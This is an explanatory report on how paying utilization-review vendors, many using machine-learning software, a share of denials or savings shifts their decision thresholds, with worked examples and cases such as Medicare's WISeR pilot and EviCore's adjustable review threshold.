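# Paying AI Review Vendors from the Denials or Savings They Produce

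## What does it mean to pay a reviewer from savings, and who is paid this way?

Utilization review checks whether medical care meets a payer's coverage rules, before or after the patient receives it. Health insurers and government programs do some of this review themselves and hire outside vendors for the rest. Many vendors now use machine-learning software to review the requests and bills they receive. Some are paid a percentage of the money their denials save, so they earn revenue only when they deny a request or bill.

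Much of the public evidence comes from Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for people 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a fixed monthly sum per member, and the insurers pay for the care.

### One request, from the doctor's office to a decision

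A doctor in Ohio might propose a steroid injection near the spine for a patient with back pain who has traditional Medicare. Since January 2026, that injection has fallen under WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which technology companies review selected services. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' announcement of the pilot (CMS, 2025), the doctor's office sends a request and the supporting records to the company, either directly or through Medicare's regional claims contractor.

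The vendor's software then compares the records with Medicare's written criteria for the injection. In a simple design, a model scores each request on how well it fits the criteria. The software automatically approves requests above a threshold and sends the others to a person. Some Medicare Advantage insurers told CMS that approvals had become almost instant for services with very clear criteria. Refusals are slower because a person has to take responsibility for them. In WISeR, licensed clinicians make the denial decisions, according to *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), an evidence guide from the health research organization AcademyHealth. A federal rule for Medicare Advantage likewise requires a physician or other qualified professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

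If the vendor approves, the doctor's office receives a tracking number to put on the bill, and Medicare pays if the bill is in order. If the vendor refuses, it must give detailed reasons. The office can resubmit as often as it likes and ask for a conversation between clinicians. It can also give the injection anyway and send the bill. The claims contractor will then deny the bill, which allows a formal appeal.

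Medicare pays the vendor a percentage of the spending its reviews prevent, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. The vendor earns this fee only from refusals, because approving an injection prevents no spending.

### Three moments for review

The Ohio doctor's office went through prior authorization, a review that the doctor or hospital requests before giving care. In WISeR the request is voluntary, but a doctor who skips it faces a pre-payment review instead. After the patient has had the injection and the bill has arrived, the vendor asks for the records and decides whether Medicare should pay.

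A post-payment audit comes later still. The reviewer examines bills that the payer has already settled and reclaims money where it finds an error. The trade calls this "pay and chase", according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The chapter also explains why there is so much money to reclaim. Medicare's claims contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023. By law they must pay a claim with no visible defect within 30 days, and they review only a small number by hand before paying.

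Software and people divide the work of an audit much as they do in prior authorization. Performant Healthcare audits claims for Medicare and private insurers. Its annual *Form 10-K* (2025) describes algorithms that screen millions of claims for likely errors. When an error seems likely enough, the company requests the medical records, and nurses and coding experts read them.

A wrong denial before treatment can leave the patient without care. If the denial comes after treatment, the doctor or hospital usually bears the first loss, because it has already done the work and isn't paid for it.

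### Four ways to pay the reviewer

A flat fee is a set amount per case, per member or per month, whatever the decision. A contingency fee is a percentage of the money that the reviewer recovers or saves. Share-of-savings pay, as in WISeR, is a contingency fee based on avoided spending. Under a risk contract, the vendor takes on the cost of the claims and keeps some or all of the difference if spending is below an agreed amount.

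The table shows each arrangement applied to the same $10,000 procedure. The rates are invented. The flat fee is $40 a case, and the vendor earns 10 percent wherever it is paid a percentage.

| Type of pay | Vendor approves, or lets a past payment stand | Vendor denies, and the denial holds |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per case | $40 | $40 |
| Contingency fee on money recovered | $0 | $1,000 |
| Share of savings | $0 | $1,000 |
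| Risk contract | Bears the $10,000 cost | Keeps up to $10,000 |

The risk contract ties by far the most money to a single decision, though people rarely describe it as payment for denials. A flat fee does not depend on individual decisions, but the vendor still has a weaker and slower incentive to reduce spending, because a buyer who wants lower spending can give the next contract to whichever firm delivered it.

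The two middle rows look identical, but they differ in how easily anyone can check the bill. An auditor can document the $10,000 it recovered, while a vendor that claims to have avoided $10,000 in spending needs a baseline, an estimate of what the payer would have spent without the review. If the patient whose injection the vendor refused has physical therapy instead, the true saving is the difference in cost between the two. Deterrence is a larger complication. According to AcademyHealth, prior authorization cuts spending through refusals and switches to cheaper care, but most of all through requests that doctors never send because they expect a refusal or want to avoid the paperwork. Unsent requests leave no denial to count, so whether the vendor earns anything from them depends on how the contract defines savings.

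Contracts can also provide for taking back a fee, which is known as recoupment. According to CGS's *Performant, the Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Ask-the-Contractor Teleconference (ACT)* (2022), a published set of provider questions and answers, the auditor receives no contingency fee for overturned denials. The auditor still earns the same fee for a wrong denial as for a correct one if nobody contests it.

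### How common each type is

Contingency pay seems to be the normal arrangement among claims auditors. Performant Healthcare got 46 percent of its $123.0 million in 2024 revenue from audits and 50 percent from eligibility work, which means finding cases where another insurer should have paid. It earns contingency fees on both. Its public clients include Medicare, whose recovery auditors all work for a share of the overpayments they recover. States pay auditors on similar terms. The Colorado Department of Health Care Policy & Financing's *Contract Amendment #2* (2025) extends an audit contract with Health Management Systems and lists the maximum amount payable in each fiscal year from 2022 to 2026 as "Contingency Based".

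Firms that review care in advance are paid in more varied ways. Evolent Health manages cancer, heart and musculoskeletal care for insurers. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) uses the term "performance-based" for contracts in which the company takes financial responsibility for the cost of care, ranging from a share of gains and losses to substantially all of the cost. The Performance Suite, the product line with these contracts, brought in $1,127 million in 2025, or 60 percent of total revenue, according to the *Revenue Recognition* note in the company's accounts. A second line, for which insurers pay a fee per member, brought in $353 million.

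Evolent Health's risk contracts bring in more revenue than its fee contracts, but the fee contracts cover far more people. *Evolent Announces Fourth Quarter 2025 Results and Full Year 2025 Results* lists an average of about 6.5 million covered lives in the Performance Suite, which holds the risk contracts, and 78 million in the per-member line, which holds the fee contracts. (The same member can be counted more than once, since the company had about 40 million unique members.) The risk contracts bring in roughly $174 per life per year and the fee contracts about $4.50, because revenue under a risk contract has to cover the care as well as the reviewing. Anyone who judges by revenue alone will therefore overstate how many patients have a reviewer with a financial stake in their case.

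The trend is also unclear. Evolent lists a growing number of risk-sharing arrangements among its business risks, yet its Performance Suite revenue fell by 37 percent between 2024 and 2025. Two listed companies are also a small sample. Commercial insurers handle much of prior authorization but report almost nothing about it, as AcademyHealth points out, so nobody can determine the split across the whole market from filings like these.

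### Why buyers like the arrangement

The first attraction is that the buyer needs no budget. Performant Healthcare tells investors that its services require no significant upfront investment from clients, and the Colorado contract shows that a state can commission years of auditing without setting aside a fixed sum. The vendor pays for the software, the nurses and the reviews that find no errors, and has to find enough errors elsewhere to cover those costs.

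Contingency payment gives an auditor a motive to search hard. The auditor earns more by finding obscure billing errors that an inattentive employee would miss, and by using better software to find them, whereas a flat fee per claim pays the same for a careless reading as for a thorough one. A buyer who cannot judge the quality of the search can still see how much money it recovers. CMS had a similar idea for WISeR, where it set out to test paying a share of averted spending instead of buying services in its traditional way.

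These payment arrangements matter because there is a lot of improper spending to find. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has kept Medicare on its High Risk List since 1990. Traditional Medicare spent nearly $481 billion on about 34 million people in 2025, according to GAO's *Medicare*, an audit from November 2026. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) estimates that 6.55 percent of traditional Medicare's payments that fiscal year, or $28.83 billion, were improper. Including Medicare Advantage and the drug benefit, the estimate is $56.7 billion.

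"Improper" is broader than "wasted" and covers any payment that did not meet the program's requirements, including underpayments and payments where the file held too little information to tell. Reviewers estimate the figure for traditional Medicare by checking a random sample of claims, about 37,500 in 2025, against the records. MedPAC reports that missing or insufficient documents accounted for 68 percent of the improper amount. That is around $19.6 billion in payments for care that may have been justified, which leaves about $9 billion for every other kind of error. A vendor that earns money from denials can therefore find plenty of claims to deny over missing documents without identifying any unnecessary treatment.

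Particular services provide better evidence of real waste. AcademyHealth cites skin substitutes, bandage-like products for wounds, on which traditional Medicare spent about $250 million in 2019 and more than $10 billion in 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers, which restricted the products, spent about 93 percent less on them for clinically similar patients. Those insurers profit from restricting care, so their lower spending does not by itself prove that traditional Medicare's extra spending was waste, but medical need seems unlikely to explain a fortyfold increase in five years.

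The evidence is clearer for scheduled, nonemergency ambulance rides. Spending on them fell by 77 percent when Medicare began to require prior authorization, according to a study that followed 1.7 million beneficiaries and compared states with and without the requirement. The researchers detected no worsening in the measures of health and access they tracked. Medicare's ordinary claims contractors did the reviewing, years before WISeR introduced what CMS calls a novel payment approach. The result is therefore good evidence for reviewing a badly abused service, but no evidence that the reviewer has to earn a share of the savings.

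### Buyer, vendor and the person affected

Every outsourced decision involves a buyer that pays for care, a vendor that the buyer hires to do the reviewing, and a person who needs the treatment or benefit. That person's doctor or hospital often has money at stake too, but only the buyer and the vendor sign the contract.

Performant Healthcare writes that because it earns fees from success, "our business objectives are aligned with those of our clients". That is a fair description of the vendor and the buyer, but both can gain from a decision that breaks the coverage rules. If the $10,000 procedure described earlier met every criterion, but the vendor refused it anyway and nobody appealed, the vendor would earn $1,000 and the buyer would keep $9,000 that it owed. The whole loss would fall on someone outside the contract. In this report, a decision is therefore aligned when it matches the coverage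 or eligibility rules, whoever gains from it.

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 13 percent of the Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials it examined were for services that met Medicare's coverage rules. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied about 7.7 percent of them. If 13 percent of those denials were also wrong, that was about 530,000 wrong denials in a year. This estimate suggests that how reviewers are paid could affect many decisions, but it covers all denials, however the reviewer was paid, so it can't show that savings-based pay caused any of the wrong ones.

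Buyers will not see the problem in their own accounts. AcademyHealth describes a study of Medicare drug plans by Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, in which restrictions such as prior authorization saved about $96 per beneficiary per year and created about $10 in paperwork costs. That is an excellent return for the insurer, but it leaves out the time doctors' offices spent on the requests and the delays for patients.

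A government buyer's position is stranger than a private insurer's because the government sets the rules. CMS says WISeR does not change what Medicare covers, so a wrong denial under the program defeats the agency's stated purpose even though it saves the agency money.

Wrong approvals also break the rules, and they can harm the same patients. CMS argued for the pilot by citing a 2019 study of Medicare claims, which estimated that treatment by providers later charged with fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

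## How does a share of savings change where a model draws the line?

A reviewer is rarely certain whether a request meets the rules, so whoever sets the threshold has to choose how much doubt justifies a refusal. The best choice for them depends on how much they lose from a wrong refusal and from a wrong approval. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how far a share of savings can move the threshold.

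### A reviewer who counts both mistakes

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a request meets the coverage rules. The treatment costs V dollars. A wrong denial harms the patient by H dollars, counting worse health, lost time and other losses.

If the reviewer denies the request, there is a probability of 1 − p that it broke the rules, and then the denial avoids V in improper spending. There is a probability of p that it met the rules, and then the denial does harm H. Money kept through a wrong denial does not count as a gain, because the payer owed it. Denying is therefore worthwhile on average when

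(1 − p)V > pH, which is the same as p < V / (V + H).

With V = $5,000 and H = $15,000, the line is 5,000 / 20,000, or 0.25. The reviewer should deny requests with less than a 25 percent chance of meeting the rules and approve the rest, though some of those will probably break the rules. The reviewer should approve even a request with a 30 percent chance, because the harm of a wrong denial is three times the money at stake.

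This is a standard result in machine learning. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version and points out that it can be rational to act against the likelier possibility. For example, a bank may refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Ordinary learning algorithms aim for the fewest errors, which puts the line at 0.5, but that line is best only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. One could argue that coverage rules don't specify how to weigh harm, so a reviewer who follows them faithfully should make as few errors as possible and use 0.5. The vendor's line is far above both figures.

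### A vendor with a 25 percent share

Now suppose the vendor earns 25 percent of V, or $1,250, for each denial that stands, and nothing for an approval. A denial also costs the vendor $100 more than an approval, because a clinician has to review it. If an appeal overturns the denial, the vendor loses the fee, as Medicare's recovery auditors do. Healthcare Dive reported on contracts that pay those auditors only after a finding has passed the second of five levels of appeal.

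Let a be the share of wrong denials that appeals overturn, and assume that correct denials always stand. The vendor then keeps its fee with probability 1 − ap, and gains from denying when

1,250 × (1 − ap) > 100.

If appeals overturn 10 percent of wrong denials, the vendor can expect to gain from denying a request at every value of p. Even when it is certain that the request meets the rules, it can expect $1,125 in fees from a denial, or $1,025 after the cost of the denial.

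Even if appeals overturn every wrong denial, the vendor gains on average from denying a request when p, the chance that the request meets the rules, is below 0.92. Suppose the vendor denies ten requests that each have a 90 percent chance of meeting the rules. On average, nine denials are overturned and cost the vendor $100 each, while one stands and earns it $1,150 after costs, for a net gain of $250.

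The table shows what each party gains or loses by denying a request instead of approving it.

| | Request breaks the rules | Request meets the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who counts both mistakes | Gains $5,000 | Loses $15,000 |
| Vendor, if appeals overturn 10% of wrong denials | Gains $1,150 | Gains $1,025 on average |
| Vendor, if appeals overturn all wrong denials | Gains $1,150 | Loses $100 |

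In the second row, denial pays the vendor more whatever the truth is. Elkan shows that the best policy in such a case is always to choose the better-paying option. A more accurate model would not change the vendor's decisions, because the vendor would deny the request even if it knew the answer.

In the third row, the vendor loses only the $100 it spent on issuing a wrong denial. Taking back the fee removes the vendor's gain but imposes none of the $15,000 loss. A penalty for wrong denials could impose some of that loss. The vendor's calculation does not include the harm H. If H were $150,000, the reviewer who counts both mistakes would lower the line to about 0.03, while the vendor's line would stay at 0.92.

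### How much depends on the invented numbers?

With these fees and costs, the vendor would have a financial reason to approve a request it knew met the rules only if appeals reversed more than 92 percent of wrong denials.

Cutting the vendor's percentage lowers its line gradually. With a 5 percent share, the fee is $250, and the line is 0.60 if appeals catch every mistake. Under a risk contract, the vendor keeps the whole $5,000, which raises the line to 0.98. But that vendor may also have to pay for later care if the patient gets sicker, so it can bear some of the cost of the harm.

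The vendor's decision also depends on the price of the service. A 25 percent share of a $300 test is $75, which is less than a denial costs the vendor, so the vendor would approve the test even if it plainly broke the rules. The same contract can therefore lead the vendor to wrongly approve cheap services and wrongly deny expensive ones.

The harm figure, H, is the most questionable input. If appeals quickly reversed every wrong denial, patients would suffer a delay and some paperwork instead of going without treatment. With H at $2,000, the line for someone who counts both mistakes rises to 0.71, much closer to the vendor's 0.92. Taking back the fee therefore works best when appeals are fast and nearly complete.

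The effect on a batch of requests depends on how many fall between the two lines. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 requests at $5,000 each, 700 have a 95 percent chance of meeting the rules, 200 have a 60 percent chance and 100 have a 10 percent chance. A reviewer with a line at 0.25 denies only the last 100, and about 10 of those denials are wrong. A vendor with a line at 0.92 also denies the middle group, which adds 80 correct denials and 120 wrong ones. The vendor makes an extra $80,000 in profit, even though appeals reverse all 120 wrong denials.

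If appeals caught only 10 percent of wrong denials, the vendor would make the most money by denying all 1,000 requests, about 795 of them wrongly. No vendor could do this for long, because doctors and the buyer would notice. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast of how many requests a real vendor denies, but it does show that the fee itself does nothing to limit denials.

An engineer can build the vendor's line into the software without intending harm. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, shows how to tune a model's decisions to a "business metric", which in its fraud example depends on the amount of each transaction. An engineer who followed this ordinary practice with the vendor's revenue as the metric would end up with the vendor's line.

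A buyer might not see a change in the line from the quality scores that vendors report. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) sorts such scores by the kind of decision they suit. The popular AUC-ROC score measures how well a model ranks cases against each other, and the paper assigns it to decisions that ration a fixed number of places. But in coverage review, each request should succeed or fail on its own merits. A model that ranks requests very well has the same high AUC-ROC whether its owner sets the line at 0.25 or 0.92.

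### Paying for one part of a job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the wider problem of jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of whatever the test covers. In the paper's model, pay for one task also draws attention away from the others.

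Their clearest result concerns a builder who renovates a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without care is worthless. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, every hour spent on care costs the builder some of the bonus, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. The homeowner is better off paying a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

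The result is this stark because of the assumptions that each hour spent on care leaves exactly one hour less for speed and that a careless job has no value. In the more general version of the model, the best bonus shrinks as the tasks compete more for the worker's time, but not necessarily to zero.

In coverage review, the measured task is avoiding spending, and the unmeasured one is applying the rules correctly. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, a savings share is probably most dangerous where correctness is hard to check, and may be safe where it is easy to check. They note that commercial building contracts often include bonuses or penalties for timing, which they attribute to the commercial buyer's ability to specify and monitor quality. A duplicate bill is similarly easy to check, since anyone can confirm that a hospital charged twice for one scan. Whether a patient's back pain justifies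 an injection is harder to check, like the quality of a home renovation.

The comparison is imperfect because the builder has to divide limited hours, while a vendor can move a threshold in seconds. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) is closer to the vendor's case. It shows that contracts that pay for something other than the employer's real goal generally fail to produce the best possible incentives, even when the worker does not mind risk. How well such a contract works depends on how closely the measure and the goal move together. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe Baker's model, the problem arises because the employer cannot tell what circumstances the worker acted in. Similarly, whether a denial is right depends on the request, but the vendor's fee is the same either way.

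In the batch of 1,000 requests, the vendor's profit from a denial is only loosely connected to the denial's value. Denying a request with a 10 percent chance of meeting the rules is worth $3,000 on average, counting the harm from both wrong approvals and wrong denials. Denying one with a 95 percent chance does $14,000 of net damage. If appeals overturn 10 percent of wrong denials, the vendor expects to earn about $1,138 from the first denial and $1,031 from the second, a drop of 9 percent.

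### Flat fees and careless reading

Under a flat fee, the vendor in this example would approve everything, because it receives the same amount either way and a denial costs it $100 more. Its line would be at zero, which is also wrong, since some requests plainly break the rules.

More broadly, a flat fee gives the vendor no financial reason to review a case carefully. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) analyzes this problem for a client that hires a firm to build a prediction model, such as a hospital buying software that decides which patients to admit. The firm can save money by labeling fewer training examples or buying cheaper labels, and the hospital cannot see this. If the finished model is right 74 percent of the time, the hospital cannot tell whether the firm was lazy or worked hard and had bad luck with its data. Under a flat fee, the firm profits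 most by delivering the cheapest work it can, and paying more does not help unless the payment depends on the result.

Patent offices provide some evidence. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office earn work credits for finishing an application, whether they grant it or the applicant gives up. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) tracks individual examiners through 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts the time allowed per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. For patent applications in artificial intelligence, examiners at the lowest grade studied had 45.1 hours and those at the highest had 23.4. As their time shrank, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the rejections that need long searches, and granted more patents.

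Promotion to the upper grades also brings less supervision, which could explain part of the change. Frakes and Wasserman dealt with this by comparing several kinds of promotion and pay raise, only some of which reduce the time allowed. Their conclusion that the extra patents were invalid also depends on the assumption that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

The examiners' haste led to approvals because an application legally counts as valid unless the examiner can give reasons against it. In coverage review, haste could lead to approvals or denials, depending on the default. A careless vendor will let bad requests through if its software approves by default, but if a request fails whenever a document is missing, the vendor will deny it without asking the doctor's office for the document.

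A federal audit program shows how much a buyer can lose by paying for work regardless of what it finds. Between 2007 and early 2012, CMS paid contractors $102 million to look for overpayments in Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes. It covered their costs and added an award if they met certain targets. The contractors identified less than $20 million in potential overpayments, according to GAO's *National Medicaid Audit Program* (2012). In one state, CMS assigned 81 audits of providers that seemed to bill for more than 24 hours of work in a day, but they turned out to be large practices with many staff.

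An auditor on contingency pay would have had to pay for those 81 audits itself, and might have dropped that kind of lead sooner. But the program is weak evidence against flat pay. GAO blamed the failures mainly on a federal database that lacked basic details such as providers' names, and the contractors had told CMS that the data was poor. CMS chose the database and the audit targets, so a different fee might not have saved the program. CMS let the contract for selecting leads expire in 2013.

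A savings share does not necessarily make a vendor read more carefully either. It rewards a thorough search for things to deny but gives much less reason to check that a denial is right. Suppose a request has a 60 percent chance of meeting the rules, and a closer look at the records would settle the question. For someone who counts both wrong approvals and wrong denials, that look is worth up to $2,000, because they would otherwise approve the request and the look gives them a 40 percent chance of avoiding $5,000 in improper spending. For the vendor with a 25 percent share, the look is worth at most $60 if appeals overturn every wrong denial, because it saves only the $100 cost of a failed denial in 60 percent of cases. If appeals overturn only 10 percent of wrong denials, the look is worth nothing to the vendor.

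### What the calculation leaves out

Real vendors have other reasons to be careful, and some push them toward approval, most obviously the fear of complaints. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, studied officials who decide what other people receive, including medical procedures and immigration status. People who are wrongly refused often complain, while people who wrongly get what they want do not. An official whose superiors rely on complaints therefore has a reason to give in.

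Police in Los Angeles may have reacted similarly when their department began investigating every complaint in 1998. Narcotics arrests fell by half over the next three years, according to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, an account of Prendergast's research, although other things were changing in the city too.

This pressure is probably weaker for a vendor with a savings share. Prendergast's official loses part of a salary when an investigation finds a mistake, while the vendor loses only its fee for that denial. Prendergast also observes that agencies do not usually reward benefit officials for denying claims. He advises overseers to ignore some complaints and look harder at cases where nobody complained, so that officials dare to refuse claims. That advice could make matters worse if applied to a vendor that already profits from refusing.

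A vendor's reputation and contract renewal depend on who judges its work. A government that faces angry doctors and newspaper stories may drop a vendor that denies too much, while an insurer that compares vendors by how much spending they avoided may drop one that denies too little. Vendors paid a flat fee face both pressures too.

Nurses and doctors who review cases may care about getting them right, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for people who do good work without a bonus. But caring about the work doesn't guarantee that reviewers will follow the coverage rules. Prendergast (2007) argues in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* that officials who work because they care about the job should be biased. Some jobs are best done by people who favor the client more than their employer would, and others by people who are more hostile to the client. He adds that the people who choose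 a job will not necessarily have the bias that suits it. A clinician who entered the work to help patients might approve too much, and one who wanted to stop waste might deny too much.

Requiring a clinician to sign each denial pushes toward approval because the clinician may refuse and because the time spent reading makes each denial more expensive. If a careful reading raised the cost of a denial from $100 to $300, the vendor's line would fall from 0.92 to 0.76, provided that appeals overturned every wrong denial. If appeals overturned only 10 percent of wrong denials, the vendor would still profit from denying every request, so the requirement would protect patients only when a clinician was willing to refuse to sign.

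## Which parts of a review system can a vendor adjust to raise savings?

A vendor can show more savings without telling anyone to deny more requests. It can change when software passes a request to a person, what the written guidelines require, which documents a doctor must send, which past decisions a model learns from, how it instructs a language model, or what price an algorithm recommends. The fullest public account of such an adjustment concerns EviCore, the largest US company that reviews prior authorization requests for insurers.

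### The threshold for human review

EviCore belongs to the insurer Cigna and works for more than 100 insurers, covering about 100 million people. *Inside the Company Helping America's Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Treatments* (Miller, Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) is a joint investigation of the company by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and the Capitol Forum. It is based on internal documents, company data and dozens of interviews, almost all with people who asked for anonymity because they still worked in the industry.

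When a doctor's office enters a request, EviCore's software scores its chance of approval. The software can approve a request but cannot deny one. Requests that score below a threshold go to nurses and doctors, who consult the company's guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Five former employees told ProPublica that EviCore could move this threshold, which some insiders called "the dial". EviCore could get more denials by sending reviewers every request that scored below 95 percent instead of only those below 75 percent.

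In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 requests, 600 score 95 percent or higher, 240 score between 75 and 95 percent with an average of 85, and 160 score below 75 percent with an average of 50. With the threshold at 75 percent, people read 160 requests and, if the scores are accurate, deny 80. At 95 percent, they read 400 and deny 116. Raising the threshold increases denials by 45 percent, though nobody has changed a guideline or asked a reviewer to be stricter.

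If the reviewers apply the rules correctly, those 36 extra denials are requests that the software would have wrongly approved at the lower threshold. Much therefore depends on how well people read the extra cases. Gail Miller, a physician who worked at EviCore for nine months, said that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, often on requests from outside her specialty. A former account executive said that human reviewers notice gray areas that the algorithm might miss, and that the company would raise the denial rate this way. Reviewers are most likely to deny a request that meets the rules when it falls in a gray area.

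EviCore had several commercial reasons to want savings. Some insurers paid it a flat rate for reviewing requests, but its risk contracts were more lucrative. Under such a contract, if an insurer had been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans, EviCore kept any savings below that figure or split them with the insurer. It also promised insurers that every $1 they paid it would reduce their spending on care and other costs by $3, and its salespeople boasted of a 15 percent increase in denials.

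Former employees said that when EviCore's software wasn't producing enough savings to prove its worth, the company sometimes adjusted it without its clients' knowledge. One of them described pressure from business leaders to show an impact large enough "to justify the contracts with clients". A flat fee doesn't remove that pressure, because an insurer that pays $2 million a year and was promised a 3-to-1 return will look for $6 million in savings when the contract comes up for renewal.

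EviCore also changed the algorithm to approve more requests when insurers asked it to, after doctors or employers complained about rejections. A former employee said Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to reviewers. Aetna replied that it never automates denials on medical grounds, and Cigna did not answer questions about such plans.

In Arkansas, which requires companies to publish denial rates, EviCore has denied almost 20 percent of requests in full or in part since 2021. The comparable rate in Medicare Advantage was about 7 percent in 2022. The difference is only weak evidence that the system was tuned to deny more requests, because insurers send EviCore their most specialized and expensive procedures, and any reviewer might deny those more often.

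Cigna, replying for EviCore, said the company used algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care, and that savings were a natural result of better care and less waste. It also said the teams that develop algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. That separation could keep salespeople from pressuring reviewing doctors, but it would not prevent changes to the threshold, because the people who set it are not separated from the people who negotiate the contracts.

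Regulators have taken little public action on these adjustments. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard, though he doubted that a firm with such contracts could be objective. Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000 in 2024 for more than 77 violations in 196 files. The main news about the company since then seems to be a press release, Black Book Research's *eviCore by Evernorth Rated #1* (2026), which reports high scores from EviCore's health-plan clients. Insurers benefit from lower spending, so their satisfaction is not evidence that the denials were right.

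### The written guidelines

Software and human reviewers both compare requests with written guidelines, so a stricter guideline affects both. A vendor that writes its own guidelines, as EviCore does, can follow them perfectly and still deny care that the patient's plan covers. Anyone who checked those decisions against the guidelines would find no errors.

A guideline can also become stricter if the vendor neglects it. In 2018, a federal audit found that EviCore had contributed to "inappropriate denials" for 30 patients of one Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer because it had not kept its cancer guidelines up to date. EviCore retrained its staff afterward. In a 2023 academic study of EviCore's criteria for lower-spine imaging, two of the five medical experts recommended against using the criteria at all.

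Managers can also vary how strictly reviewers apply an unchanged guideline. A former employee in EviCore's radiation oncology program recalled executives asking for closer attention to the guidelines for a particular client "because we're not showing savings". EviCore says it bases decisions only on the guidelines and interprets them the same way for every client.

The case of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old maintenance worker in Ohio, shows why it is hard to prove that a guideline is too strict. Cupp had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and a scan showed his heart was pumping poorly. His doctor twice requested a heart catheterization, which costs around $3,500, and EviCore refused both times. It later approved a stress test, which costs about $315. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. Three of the four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted thought the catheterization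 was appropriate, while the fourth would have started with the stress test. When specialists disagree like this, a guideline that favors the cheaper test can save money across thousands of patients without any single decision looking clearly wrong.

One set of criteria can affect many people. Bloomberg Law's *Anthem Gets Nod for $12.9 Million Deal Over Mental Health Rules* (2025) describes a proposed settlement for nearly 19,000 people whose requests for mental health or addiction treatment the insurer Anthem had denied under the same guidelines. The patients claimed the guidelines were too restrictive. Because the case settled, no trial decided whether they were right.

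### The documents a doctor has to send

A vendor can demand more proof that a patient meets the medical criteria without changing the criteria themselves. EviCore says it most often denies requests because the doctor left out necessary information. Careless doctors and excessive demands would both produce that pattern, so it's impossible to tell which is to blame from the reason on the denial letter.

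Carelon, the second-largest reviewer, was sued over this kind of denial when it was called AIM Specialty Health. *Medicare Advantage Whistleblower Complaint Settles for $13 Million* (2022), a press release from the whistleblower's lawyers at Hughes Socol Piers Resnick & Dym, says the complaint alleged that AIM wrongly denied MRI scans, heart stress tests, sleep studies and other tests to people in Medicare Advantage plans. ProPublica reports an allegation that the company set its fax machines to accept only 5 to 10 pages, then denied longer requests for having too little documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and admitted no fault. If the fax allegation is true, those denials would have looked like ordinary denials for missing records in the files.

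AIM also ran different "benefit models" for different clients and periods. Analysis Group consultants working for the defense compared denial rates among these models, according to their summary, *United States ex rel. Dr. Susan Nedza v. American Imaging Management*. They say their work contributed to a favorable settlement for AIM. The same comparison could help a buyer find out whether its settings were stricter than other clients'.

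*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found that the letters AI wrote for doctors were strong on clinical content but weak on administrative requirements. One such requirement is step therapy, which makes the patient try a cheaper drug first. GPT-4o earned full credit for anticipating a denial in half of 16 step therapy scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a nearly perfect score. A doctor's choice of software could therefore affect whether a medically sound request succeeds.

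A vendor that designs the request form controls how much information its model gets about the patient. In *Disparities in AI-Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o act as an insurer's medical reviewer in 19,900 simulated decisions about patients with the same tongue cancer. It chose between rebuilding the tongue with tissue from the forearm and using a cheaper skin graft. When given few clinical details, it approved the forearm tissue for between 16 and 73 percent of patients, depending on details such as age, race and drinking. When the researchers added facts about the tumor and a statement that the forearm tissue would give better results, approval rose to 99 or 100 percent for every combination of age, sex and race. Because of that statement, the tumor facts may explain only part of the increase.

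A reviewer can also put a request on hold. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), which simulates these workflows to test AI agents, the insurer's nurse can approve a request, pass it to a physician or hold it for more information. If the doctor never replies to a hold, the insurer saves as much as it would from a denial, but the case may not appear in the denial rate.

### The past decisions a model learns from

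To build a model that scores requests, engineers need past requests that are each labeled with an answer. The easiest label to get is the reviewer's original decision. A model trained on these labels predicts what reviewers would decide, which differs from what the rules require wherever reviewers made mistakes.

Appeals correct some of those mistakes. But a denial that nobody appealed looks the same in the data whether it was right or wrong, and the model treats both as examples of requests to deny.

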